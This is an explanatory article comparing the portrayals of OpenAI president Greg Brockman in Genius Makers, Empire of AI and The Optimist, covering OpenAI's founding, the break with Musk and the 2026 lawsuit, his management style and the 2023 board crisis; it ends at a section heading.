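# Greg Brockman as portrayed in Genius Makers, Empire of AI and The Optimist

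## Greg Brockman, the three books and how they were reported

Greg Brockman, born in 1987, is an American software engineer who co-founded OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and is now its president. Three reporters have written books that portray him: Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, which came out on the same day in May 2025. Metz wrote about the scientists behind modern AI, Hao about the AI industry and its harms, and Hagey about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Brockman is a secondary figure in all three books, which limits how far their judgements of him can be relied on.

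Brockman grew up in North Dakota, enrolled at Harvard, moved to MIT and dropped out in 2010 to join Stripe, then a start-up with five employees that wrote software for online card payments. He was its first engineer, according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a podcast interview, and became its first chief technology officer in 2013. Stripe had 205 employees when he left in May 2015. Later that year he helped to found OpenAI, where he was chief technology officer until he became president in 2022. He took a sabbatical of about three months in 2024. By November 2025 he had a leading part in Altman's data-centre plans, and Goldman (2025) called him "builder-in-chief" in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that he took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026, after the executive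 Fidji Simo left. In August, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, he called the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, to tell her that her time at the company was ending.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Applying this economic definition requires no theory of intelligence, but in practice it has been little help in identifying when AGI has arrived. In the technology newsletter Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the founders had expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

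OpenAI's legal structure matters to every later dispute. Donations could not buy enough computing hardware to train large AI systems, so in 2019 Altman created a for-profit arm, a limited partnership that could take investors' money and sell products. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, notes that many employees then resigned from the nonprofit and joined the new entity. OpenAI called it a capped-profit company because investors could earn back only a fixed multiple of their stake, as much as a hundredfold in the first round, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's small board kept control, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and did so in November 2023. OpenAI has since replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit holds shares.

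Four other people appear throughout. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, when he co-founded OpenAI, and he held that post until 2019. Ilya Sutskever trained at the University of Toronto, helped develop deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems) and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. Mira Murati was chief technology officer during the 2023 crisis. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave OpenAI much of its early money, left in 2018 and later sued it.

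### What each reporter had access to

Metz drew on hundreds of interviews, according to his publisher. The book centres on Geoffrey Hinton, the professor who believed in neural networks through decades when few others did, and Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who leads the laboratory DeepMind. Metz got the idea for the book in Seoul in 2016, while watching a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go. Hackford (2021) calls the scientists the heart of the book in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, an account of a public conversation with Metz. OpenAI appears as one of several organisations, along with Google, Microsoft and Facebook, racing to build on their work.

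Metz interviewed Brockman for Wired in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old. Testimony that early is valuable because the founders had not yet fallen out in public, and no lawsuit depended on who had promised what to whom. But *Genius Makers* went to press before ChatGPT, before Brockman's presidency and before nearly everything that later made him controversial. The reporting has another limit, because a reporter who asks scientists about a laboratory will hear more about hiring, pay and research than about what its chief technology officer is like to work for.

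Hao had closer access for three days in August 2019, when she was a reporter at MIT Technology Review and visited OpenAI's offices with Brockman as her host. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, she describes herself as "the first journalist to gain extensive access to the company". Metz's Wired interviews came three years earlier, so her claim depends on the word "extensive". Her profile, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, appeared in February 2020 and became one of the foundations of *Empire of AI*.

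Hao interviewed about 260 people for Empire of AI. More than 90 were current or former OpenAI staff, and they are the most relevant sources on Brockman. The rest include Kenyan data workers and Chilean water activists, whose views Hao sets against those of Silicon Valley engineers, and few of them are likely to have met him. OpenAI and Altman declined to take part, and Hao told Big Think that the company did not respond after the book was published.

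Karen Hao's evidence about Brockman in Empire of AI comes from her own reporting in 2019 and from later interviews. In 2019 she watched and questioned him herself, but on a visit he was helping to manage. At one point he took her out to lunch while the staff held a company-wide meeting. The later interviews were free of that control, but they are second-hand accounts from people with their own quarrels and loyalties, and they don't include his response. Ninety insiders are a large sample for a company that had only a few hundred employees for much of the period, and a pattern that many of them describe separately deserves belief. An account of a single scene between two people is less reliable if only one of them talked.

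Altman gave interviews to Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, but not to Hao. Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews in all, according to PrometheusRoot's *The Optimist*, a catalogue entry on the book. She follows Altman from his childhood in St. Louis through Loopt, his first start-up, and Y Combinator to OpenAI, the board crisis and the later dispute over non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's *Book Review*, which compares the two books of 2025, finds Hagey's tighter but "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word". That tendency also affects her portrayal of Brockman. Altman's cooperation makes her book a good source on how he saw the partnership, but he has reasons to be kind to an ally, or to explain why he did not restrain one. The book is a much weaker source on what Brockman did when Altman was not present.

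Transformer also reports that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. This agreement is reassuring about the care both reporters took, but it is weaker as proof of any one event. Only a handful of people witnessed the decisive conversations of 2023, and both reporters will have approached the same people, so matching accounts may come from a single witness.

### Brockman as a founder

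All three reporters have told the story of OpenAI's founding, and Brockman has a different part in each version.

Metz tells the founding of OpenAI as a story about recruitment. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper article written two years after his book, traces the laboratory to the summer of 2015, when Musk broke with Google's Larry Page over the dangers of AI and, a few weeks later, dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Metz's Wired article of April 2016, *Inside OpenAI*, describes how Brockman then recruited the staff. Brockman had no standing in AI research, so he went to Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the founders of deep learning, who drew up a list of the best people in the field. Many of those Brockman contacted liked the idea, but each was wary of being the first to join. He picked the ten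 he wanted most, took them to a Napa Valley winery for a day, made all of them an offer and gave them three weeks to decide. Nine accepted, although some had much higher offers from the large technology companies.

No researcher wanted to join an empty laboratory, and by bringing the candidates together for the winery day, Brockman let each of them see who else might come. This fits what he told Stratechery, that he knew one person in the field in the early 2010s, asked for introductions, and found that they kept leading him back to the cleverest of his college friends. In a history of scientists, he is the organiser who assembled them, which is an important part but not a prominent one. The publisher's summary of *Genius Makers* describes OpenAI as a laboratory founded by Musk, and the full headline of the Wired article calls it Musk's plan.

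Hagey introduces Brockman in her biography as Altman's working partner. According to a summary of an interview with her on Audioboom, OpenAI started in January 2016 as a modest nonprofit laboratory in Brockman's apartment, with Altman and Sutskever as co-founders and Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among the backers. Other accounts give 2015 because the founders had announced it the month before. Brockman had already left Stripe, but Altman's loyalties were divided because he was still running Y Combinator. Hagey reports that Jessica Livingston, a Y Combinator co-founder, was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much of his time OpenAI was taking.

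Brockman's account of how he and Altman came together is almost offhand. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, sent him to Altman for advice, half hoping that Altman would talk him into staying. Within three minutes, Brockman told Stratechery, Altman had concluded that he was leaving Stripe and asked what he planned to do next. Both men said they were thinking of something in AI. Brockman added that Altman proposed the nonprofit form, which matters for the later disputes over who was attached to it. Brockman also claims an early interest in the technology's dangers, and recalls running a weekly reading group at Stripe on AI safety and the long-term future.

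Only Hao tries to portray Brockman's character. SuperSummary quotes her firsthand description of him as "tall and stocky with an amiable demeanor". When she asked how he led, he talked about cohesion and the chance exchanges of ideas that happen when people share a building. She did not find his answers about AGI's purpose and possible dangers very satisfactory.

For other parts of the portrait, she relied on accounts from Brockman or others. She writes that as a teenager he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think and wrote a game based on Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He put the game online, where it drew about 1,500 hits. When he joined OpenAI, he wrote in his notes that he would do anything to help bring AGI about, even work as a janitor. About a year before her visit, at a retreat for young technology entrepreneurs,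 he complained that chief technology officers never become known. He challenged the audience to name a famous CTO, and they struggled.

Hao infers from this that Brockman did not really want to be the janitor. She writes that he wanted to lead the work and to get the kind of recognition that history gives to great inventors. She quotes no statement from him to that effect, and his remark at the retreat could be read as a fair observation about a job that rarely brings fame. It was fair in his own case, judging by who got the credit in Metz's headline. Her reading still has some force, because Brockman privately offered to sweep the floors and then told a room of strangers that people in his position go unnoticed, so he had at least thought about being noticed.

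The Stratechery interview, recorded seven years after Hao's visit, supports her facts where the two overlap. Brockman again describes being struck by Turing's paper, and says that the first thing he built that had users was a chatbot game, which drew 1,500 hits in one day. His answers give mixed evidence about his motive. He says that he gave up acting for the sciences in ninth grade because he wanted to be "best in the world" at something, and that he would not have stood out at a more competitive school. This is close to the motive Hao thought she saw. But he recalls being pleased with the game because 1,500 strangers had played it and perhaps enjoyed it. He also says he left Harvard because, as head of the computer club, he was supposed to be the expert and knew that he was not, and he wanted to be among people much better than he was. Someone who mainly wanted admiration would have had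 a reason to stay. However, Brockman was describing himself while promoting a new model, and Hao's judgement had the advantage of coming from somebody else.

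## The break with Elon Musk in 2017 and 2018

In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that a for-profit company could raise the money they needed for computers, but they fell out over who should control it, and Musk left in February 2018. Brockman took part at every stage and kept a journal, which became public only in January 2026, after all three books had appeared.

### Computing power and the plan for a company

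The cost became clear while OpenAI was training software to play the video game Dota 2. Brockman testified that concentrating on the game had been his idea, according to courtroom notes by Lawler and Lopatto (2026). The first program ran on 16 processor cores. Every week the team doubled the cores and the program became twice as good. Brockman expected the gains to stop, but they never did. By June 2017 a single experiment used more than a thousand cores, and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within two months. In July Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI (2024) published both messages during the lawsuit.

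The same documents show Brockman and Musk openly discussing a for-profit company that summer. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with the laboratory, about a meeting with Musk that day. Musk had said that the nonprofit was right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman emailed Musk a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company working on AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date. On 11 August the Dota program beat the world's best players in one-on-one games, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

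### Musk or Altman

Musk wanted to run the new company and own most of it. Zilis told Brockman in early September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Local News Matters, which covered the trial, reports that Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11 per cent each. Musk also asked to appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his influence would fall to about a quarter as the board grew to 16 members.

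Altman doubted that Musk would ever give up control of OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to its early days. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman also wanted to be chief executive.

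In Hao's account, Brockman and Sutskever settle the leadership contest. Christopher Wink's reading notes on *Empire of AI* record that Musk thought Tesla was the right home for OpenAI, but that the two men chose Altman as their leader. Blinkist's *Empire of AI Book Summary* adds that Altman appealed directly to "key leaders" and told them Musk was too "erratic" for the job. Neither summary says whom the two men favoured at first, or whether Altman persuaded Brockman, who then persuaded Sutskever.

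The emails answer the first of these questions fairly well. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman "stood his ground". They had been about to make a final commitment to Musk's plan. So they leaned towards Musk, or were at least prepared to accept him, and Altman resisted before they did. The emails don't show whether Brockman influenced Sutskever, because the two men describe their change of mind as a joint one.

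Brockman also had a financial tie to Altman, one of the two candidates. His initial pay at OpenAI came as a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's wealth, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He testified that Musk did not know of this at first, and that he and Altman disclosed it in 2017 when Musk asked. The stake is relevant to any account in which Altman persuaded Brockman by argument alone, but it hardly proves that Brockman chose him for money, since Musk's plan also offered Brockman a large shareholding.

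Neither Metz nor Hagey was well placed to settle who persuaded whom. When Metz's book appeared, the emails were still private and Musk's public reason for leaving was a conflict of interest with Tesla. Hagey's book came out five months after OpenAI released the emails, but Altman, whom she interviewed, was a party to the contest. A fourth book, Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley*, shows how much the choice of central figure matters. Rivlin (2025), in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”*, tells the break as an ultimatum from Musk that Altman rejects. Brockman appears only as the owner of the flat where OpenAI began and as its next board chairman. The emails better support Hao's version on this point, because Musk was negotiating with Brockman and Sutskever, and their letter ended the talks.

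### The "Honest Thoughts" email

Sutskever sent that letter to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts", and signed it for Brockman and himself. They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that his plan gave him a way to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, yet he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could use AGI to become a dictator, and they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become one.

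They were almost as frank with Altman. They told him they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and that his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, that they had not pressed Musk about control because their shares seemed good enough, and that they had not spoken their "full truth" during the negotiation.

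Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could leave and start something else or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman replied the next morning, according to the time stamp in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. A message quoted in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* reports that Altman then told Brockman and Sutskever he needed ten days away to decide how far he could trust them.

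This makes it hard to believe that Altman had simply recruited Brockman by September. Brockman had put his name to a refusal of Musk's terms and a list of doubts about Altman in the same letter, and he risked losing both men. His close alliance with Altman in 2023 came later. The letter is unusually good evidence of Brockman's motives because he admitted to a financial one six years before anybody sued him. However, Sutskever seems to have written it, since the phrase "Greg and I" appears throughout, and it is uncertain how closely the wording matched Brockman's own thoughts.

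### Tesla and Musk's departure

In early October Zilis passed on Musk's conditions for a return to the nonprofit. He wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to it by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a period and signing an agreement not to recruit staff away. They considered this but never agreed, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's court filings. OpenAI was arguing its own side and chose the extracts in the reply, but they are longer than the ones Musk's lawyers used.

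A few weeks later Musk began to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla. Early in 2017 he had asked OpenAI for a team to help with Autopilot, Tesla's driving software, and had then hired one of the researchers who helped, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla. Brockman did not want to end up at Tesla. In November he ranked his options as first a for-profit company with suitable control, then a nonprofit with plenty of money, then quitting to start something else, and he would have taken the nonprofit over Tesla.

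The founders spent that winter looking for money. Musk at first supported an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens meant to raise $10 billion, then turned against it. On 31 January 2018 he wrote in an email that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. OpenAI's timeline summarises this as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", which is a stronger claim than the one in that email.

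Brockman replied the same evening. He wanted to expand OpenAI, and he listed "Try our best to remain a non-profit" among the ways to keep the "moral high ground". He also reported that the people they had approached showed some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. Musk could reasonably have read the email as reassurance or as notice that change was coming.

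Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. He told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. OpenAI sent him the text of its announcement before it made its capped-profit company public in March 2019. According to OpenAI, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

### Two entries in the journal

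Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal in the lawsuit and built much of their case against him on entries from autumn 2017. The date of the first entry is uncertain. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, puts it in September 2017, and Local News Matters puts it in August. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018, which must be a mistake because Musk had left OpenAI six months earlier.

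| Date | Stage of the dispute | What Brockman wrote | Musk's side | Brockman's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 (or August) | Talks over Musk's control of the for-profit company | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | He wanted a fortune more than he wanted the mission | He was weighing a choice of paths, and pay came second to the mission |
| 6 November 2017 | Talks over a commitment to the nonprofit, with Tesla as the alternative | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | He knew that assurances to Musk were false | He refused to give a commitment that he might break |

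In the September entry, Brockman asked a question about power before the one about money. He wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Accepting Musk's terms, he added, would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Money clearly mattered to Brockman, but in the "Honest Thoughts" email it had been a reason to put up with Musk, while here it was a reason to escape him. The entry is poor evidence that money alone made him break with Musk.

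The November entry is more damaging. By "b-corp" Brockman meant a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The meaning of his line about a lie depends on where it falls. Roytburg places it after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would make it an admission of deception. In OpenAI's longer extract, however, the line comes before Brockman's notes on the conversation with Musk, among thoughts about what to tell him. He wrote there that they could not say they were committed, then drafted a vaguer statement that they had concerns and wanted to see what money they could raise. On that reading, he was trying to avoid a lie.

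That explanation does not account for the rest of the entry, in which Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not see them creating a for-profit company without a nasty fight, in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting one without him. Musk had known since July that Brockman favoured a for-profit company, but Brockman feared he was hiding his wish to have it without Musk. OpenAI maintains that the preference for a for-profit was no secret and that Brockman and Sutskever had shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. That is true of the summer, but it is hard to reconcile with Brockman's word "correctly".

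Near the end he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without Musk, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he told the jury he had meant voting Musk off the board. He and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk and decided against it. But the entry also mentions the conversion, which his explanation doesn't cover.

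### Brockman's testimony in May 2026

Brockman took the stand on 4 May and was questioned by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo. He agreed that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. In 2015 he had told a prospective donor, the Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, that he would give $100,000 himself, and he conceded that he never did. Molo asked whether he had lied, and Brockman disputed the word. Molo also questioned him about his investments in companies that later made deals with OpenAI, including the chip maker Cerebras. Brockman said he believed he had disclosed his stakes in Cerebras and the computing company CoreWeave to Zilis, by then a director.

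Brockman said he wrote the $1B entry at "a fork in the road", when he was deciding between handing control to Musk and raising money through a for-profit company. He said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked why, in that case, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. According to Local News Matters, Brockman struggled to answer directly and finally conceded that he had not given it back. Sherwood News reports that he also said he had asked Altman how to donate his money, and that Altman had said he would get back to him.

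Brockman's defence was that "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and that the nonprofit itself had become enormously rich. WIRED reports that he put its stake at more than $150 billion, about five times his own, compared with the less than $150 million it ever received from donors. This is a good answer to the charge that the founders emptied the charity, but a weaker one about motive, because someone can enrich a charity and also want a fortune for himself. Molo's $30 billion figure does not show why Brockman made his choice either, because it measures how well the choice turned out for him, and nobody in 2017 could have known what the shares would be worth.

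Brockman denied the central accusation, testifying that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Xu Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. Musk's side relied on a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited that email along with the November entry when she sent the fraud claims to trial in January, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff saw substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" in her ruling.

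Zilis's email is second-hand and describes a preference, which Brockman could have held in September and dropped by November. The email could also have misled Musk if Brockman had already made up his mind. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law whom Roytburg interviewed before the trial, thought it would be hard to show fraud without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Brockman's denial that he made a promise is compatible with everything he is known to have written to Musk. But it is a narrower claim than saying he was honest with Musk, which he himself doubted in November 2017.

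### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the case. The law gave Musk three years to sue. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and he did not file until 2024.

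The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Musk's $38 million in donations came with binding conditions, whether Altman and Brockman broke them, or whether Brockman deceived him. WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said outside the court that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the finding was about dates. The January ruling does not vindicate Musk either, because the judge held only that there was enough evidence for a trial.

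Toberoff promised to appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because Musk's deadline to sue depended on a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. A successful appeal would probably first reopen the question of whether Musk sued in time, and a court would consider Brockman's motives only in a new trial.

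## His working style and the board crisis of November 2023

Goldman writes that Brockman more or less ran OpenAI until Altman became chief executive in 2019, and that he kept coding afterwards. In 2023 Time reported that he worked 60 to 100 hours a week and spent about 80 per cent of that time writing code. Former colleagues called him the hardest-working person at the company.

His colleagues mostly tell stories about how fast he works. A former engineer told Goldman that in 2020, when OpenAI needed to prove it could be a business, Brockman "basically hacked together" its first API in a weekend. The API, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models, was OpenAI's first commercial product. Brockman told Stratechery a similar story about Stripe, where the team expected to need nine months to connect its systems to the credit card networks but did it in 24 hours without sleeping.

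When OpenAI had about 200 employees, Brockman set Slack, its internal messaging program, to notify him of every message on every channel. He would turn up in an obscure technical discussion with a well-informed idea, according to the same engineer. The engineer admired him but chose carefully whom to assign to work with him, "because you weren't going to be sleeping". After a sprint, Brockman would disappear for a few weeks to recover.

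Brockman told Time that a "10x engineer", Silicon Valley's term for someone who does the work of ten, only doubles the output of a team of ten. He said he wanted to multiply the output of the whole company, so he spent much of his time "sniffing around" for blockages to clear and projects to start. Most of the complaints about him concern this habit and come from people whose projects he joined.

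### Murati, Altman and the reporting line

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) draws on anonymous interviews with current and former employees. They said Brockman had no specific portfolio and threw himself into a variety of projects, sometimes uninvited and at the last minute. He pushed staff to work at his pace and messaged some of them at all hours. Several of the teams involved reported to Murati, who had to rein him in or soothe the people he had upset.

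Hao reports Murati's opinion of Brockman in harsher terms. According to SuperSummary, Murati felt that he was "like a second CEO but a bad one" (page 346) and that his intensity drove people to burnout. Hao adds that he resisted oversight and refused to listen to anyone but Altman.

Hagey's account helps explain why Murati could not stop Brockman. According to *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's commentary on the Wall Street Journal extract from Hagey's book, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. Hagey also writes that staff had asked Altman to rein Brockman in (pages 286–287).

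Murati was in a nearly impossible position. She had Brockman's old job as chief technology officer and reported to Altman, who reported to the board that Brockman chaired. Only Altman could have enforced the reporting line, and he had his own reasons to avoid a fight with Brockman. Around the time he became chief executive, he had assured some researchers that Brockman would have less authority over them, but had also promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. Brockman has confirmed the promise but calls it informal, and says Altman insisted on it over their objections. It is unclear whether the promise still mattered in 2023.

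Altman had the same habit. In September 2022 Murati gave him a written list of complaints about his management, which became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field quotes her complaint that "we constantly get pressure to change priorities and shuffle around people and projects". She asked Altman to come directly to her when he was unsure how something was going.

 

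The passages Field quotes don't mention Brockman, but Altman bypassed Murati himself, so he was unlikely to forbid his co-founder to do it. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, when Murati complained, Altman brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. SuperSummary notes that Murati also felt Brockman "enabled" Altman's "dumb ideas" (page 350), so in her view each man weakened the checks on the other.

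Much of this evidence traces back to Murati, who had her own quarrel with both men. But other people describe the same habit. A former employee told Goldman that when something moved too slowly, Brockman would "work around people if necessary". Years earlier, some researchers close to Dario Amodei, who later left to found the rival company Anthropic, had found Brockman abrasive. The evidence that Brockman bypassed and exhausted people is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for the more serious charge of bullying is thinner.

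### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the autumn of 2023. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he was waiting for a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. After he talked to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email to D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

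Sutskever also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman, similar to the one about Altman. According to Goldman, Hagey describes its subject as Brockman's "alleged bullying". Goldman adds that a judge ordered Sutskever to produce the memo after his deposition. Reporters who reviewed Sutskever's memos in 2026 quoted the one about Altman but gave no example of bullying by Brockman. Without specific incidents, an outsider can't tell whether Sutskever meant threats and humiliation or the late-night messages that other colleagues describe.

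Sutskever's deposition shows how he gathered his material. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo about Altman came from Murati. In the same memo he wrote that Brockman had been "essentially fired from Stripe". Under questioning, he said that Murati had told him this and that it had not occurred to him to check with Brockman. The claim fits badly with Brockman's story that Patrick Collison had hoped he would stay. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process before the removals was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

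These admissions weaken the memo about Brockman less than they might seem to, because Sutskever was answering questions about the other document and he knew Brockman well. Brockman testified that the two had been "joined at the hip" until 2023, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever could have seen for himself how Brockman treated people, but he could only have heard about Stripe from others.

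Brockman even appears as the wronged party in one episode in the Altman memo. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions. In the deposition, Sutskever said his overall sense was that the conditions were unfair and Altman should have refused them outright.

### From the dismissal to the return

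On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. According to *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey's extract, they had kept only those two directors out of their discussions.

Brockman had wanted at least two of the four removed from the board or recused from some of its business. According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’* an article on his 2026 testimony, he had supported removing Toner, though he did not specify why. He had also supported removing D'Angelo, or partly recusing him, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. Hao and Hagey published a year too early to use this testimony. It shows that Brockman was a participant in the struggle over the board as well as a casualty of it, but it doesn't establish that Toner and D'Angelo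 knew what he wanted.

Sutskever told Altman on a video call on 17 November that he had been dismissed. Four minutes later, at 12:23, Sutskever told Brockman on a separate call that he was off the board but could keep his job, according to Neuron Makers. Brockman quit within hours, as Giles (2023) reported that evening in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*.

Brockman later gave his own account of the next 72 hours to Farnam Street. By the following morning, before most of the staff had threatened to leave, Altman's side was planning a backup company called "Phoenix" at his house. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered a much richer alternative. On 20 November it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and it was willing to hire OpenAI's employees too.

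More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to take up that offer. They objected to Brockman's removal from the board as well as to Altman's dismissal. Murati signed first, Field reports, and Sutskever also signed. Brockman recalls a tweet from Sutskever as the moment that changed everything.

The letter is weak evidence that the staff liked working with Brockman, because they were protesting against how the board had acted, and a share sale that would have paid many of them millions of dollars was in doubt. Murati thought him a bad manager but still signed the letter to have the decision reversed. Toner criticised her harshly for it, testifying that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind".

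Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI within five days. Brockman posted a photograph of smiling colleagues with the words "We are so back", according to Fortune (2023). Neither man recovered his board seat under the settlement. Altman regained his in March 2024, but Brockman did not. D'Angelo, whom Brockman had wanted to sideline, stayed on the board.

### How far Brockman's conduct explains the dismissal

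Hagey attributes the dismissal almost entirely to Altman's conduct. According to summaries by Al-Sibai and thezvi, her main grounds are that he concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, misled the board about safety reviews and falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. thezvi's long list of grounds mentions Brockman once, as an example of what Murati disliked about Altman's management. thezvi had argued since 2023 that Altman deserved to be fired, which may have influenced which grounds made the list, but Al-Sibai's shorter summary has the same emphasis.

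Hao writes more about what Brockman was like to work with. She uses the burnout and the uncoordinated projects to show how the company functioned under Altman, and she too treats Altman's dishonesty as the main charge against him. In her prologue, the board fails because its legal authority no longer matches the real power of employees, investors and Microsoft. In her account, Brockman's behaviour adds to the strain, but the directors could have reached the same decision about Altman without it.

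Toner's testimony supports both accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that she told the court there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Murati, also speaking of Altman, said in her deposition that her concerns were "completely management related".

The directors' offer to keep Brockman as president also suggests that they did not think his conduct bad enough for dismissal. Removing him from the board had an obvious practical purpose, since he was Altman's closest ally and could have worked for Altman's return as a director. However, the directors had spent weeks discussing whether both men were fit to run OpenAI, and they had Sutskever's second memo. Brockman's conduct probably made it easier to remove him from the board, even if it was not the main reason.

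### OpenAI's reply and Brockman's

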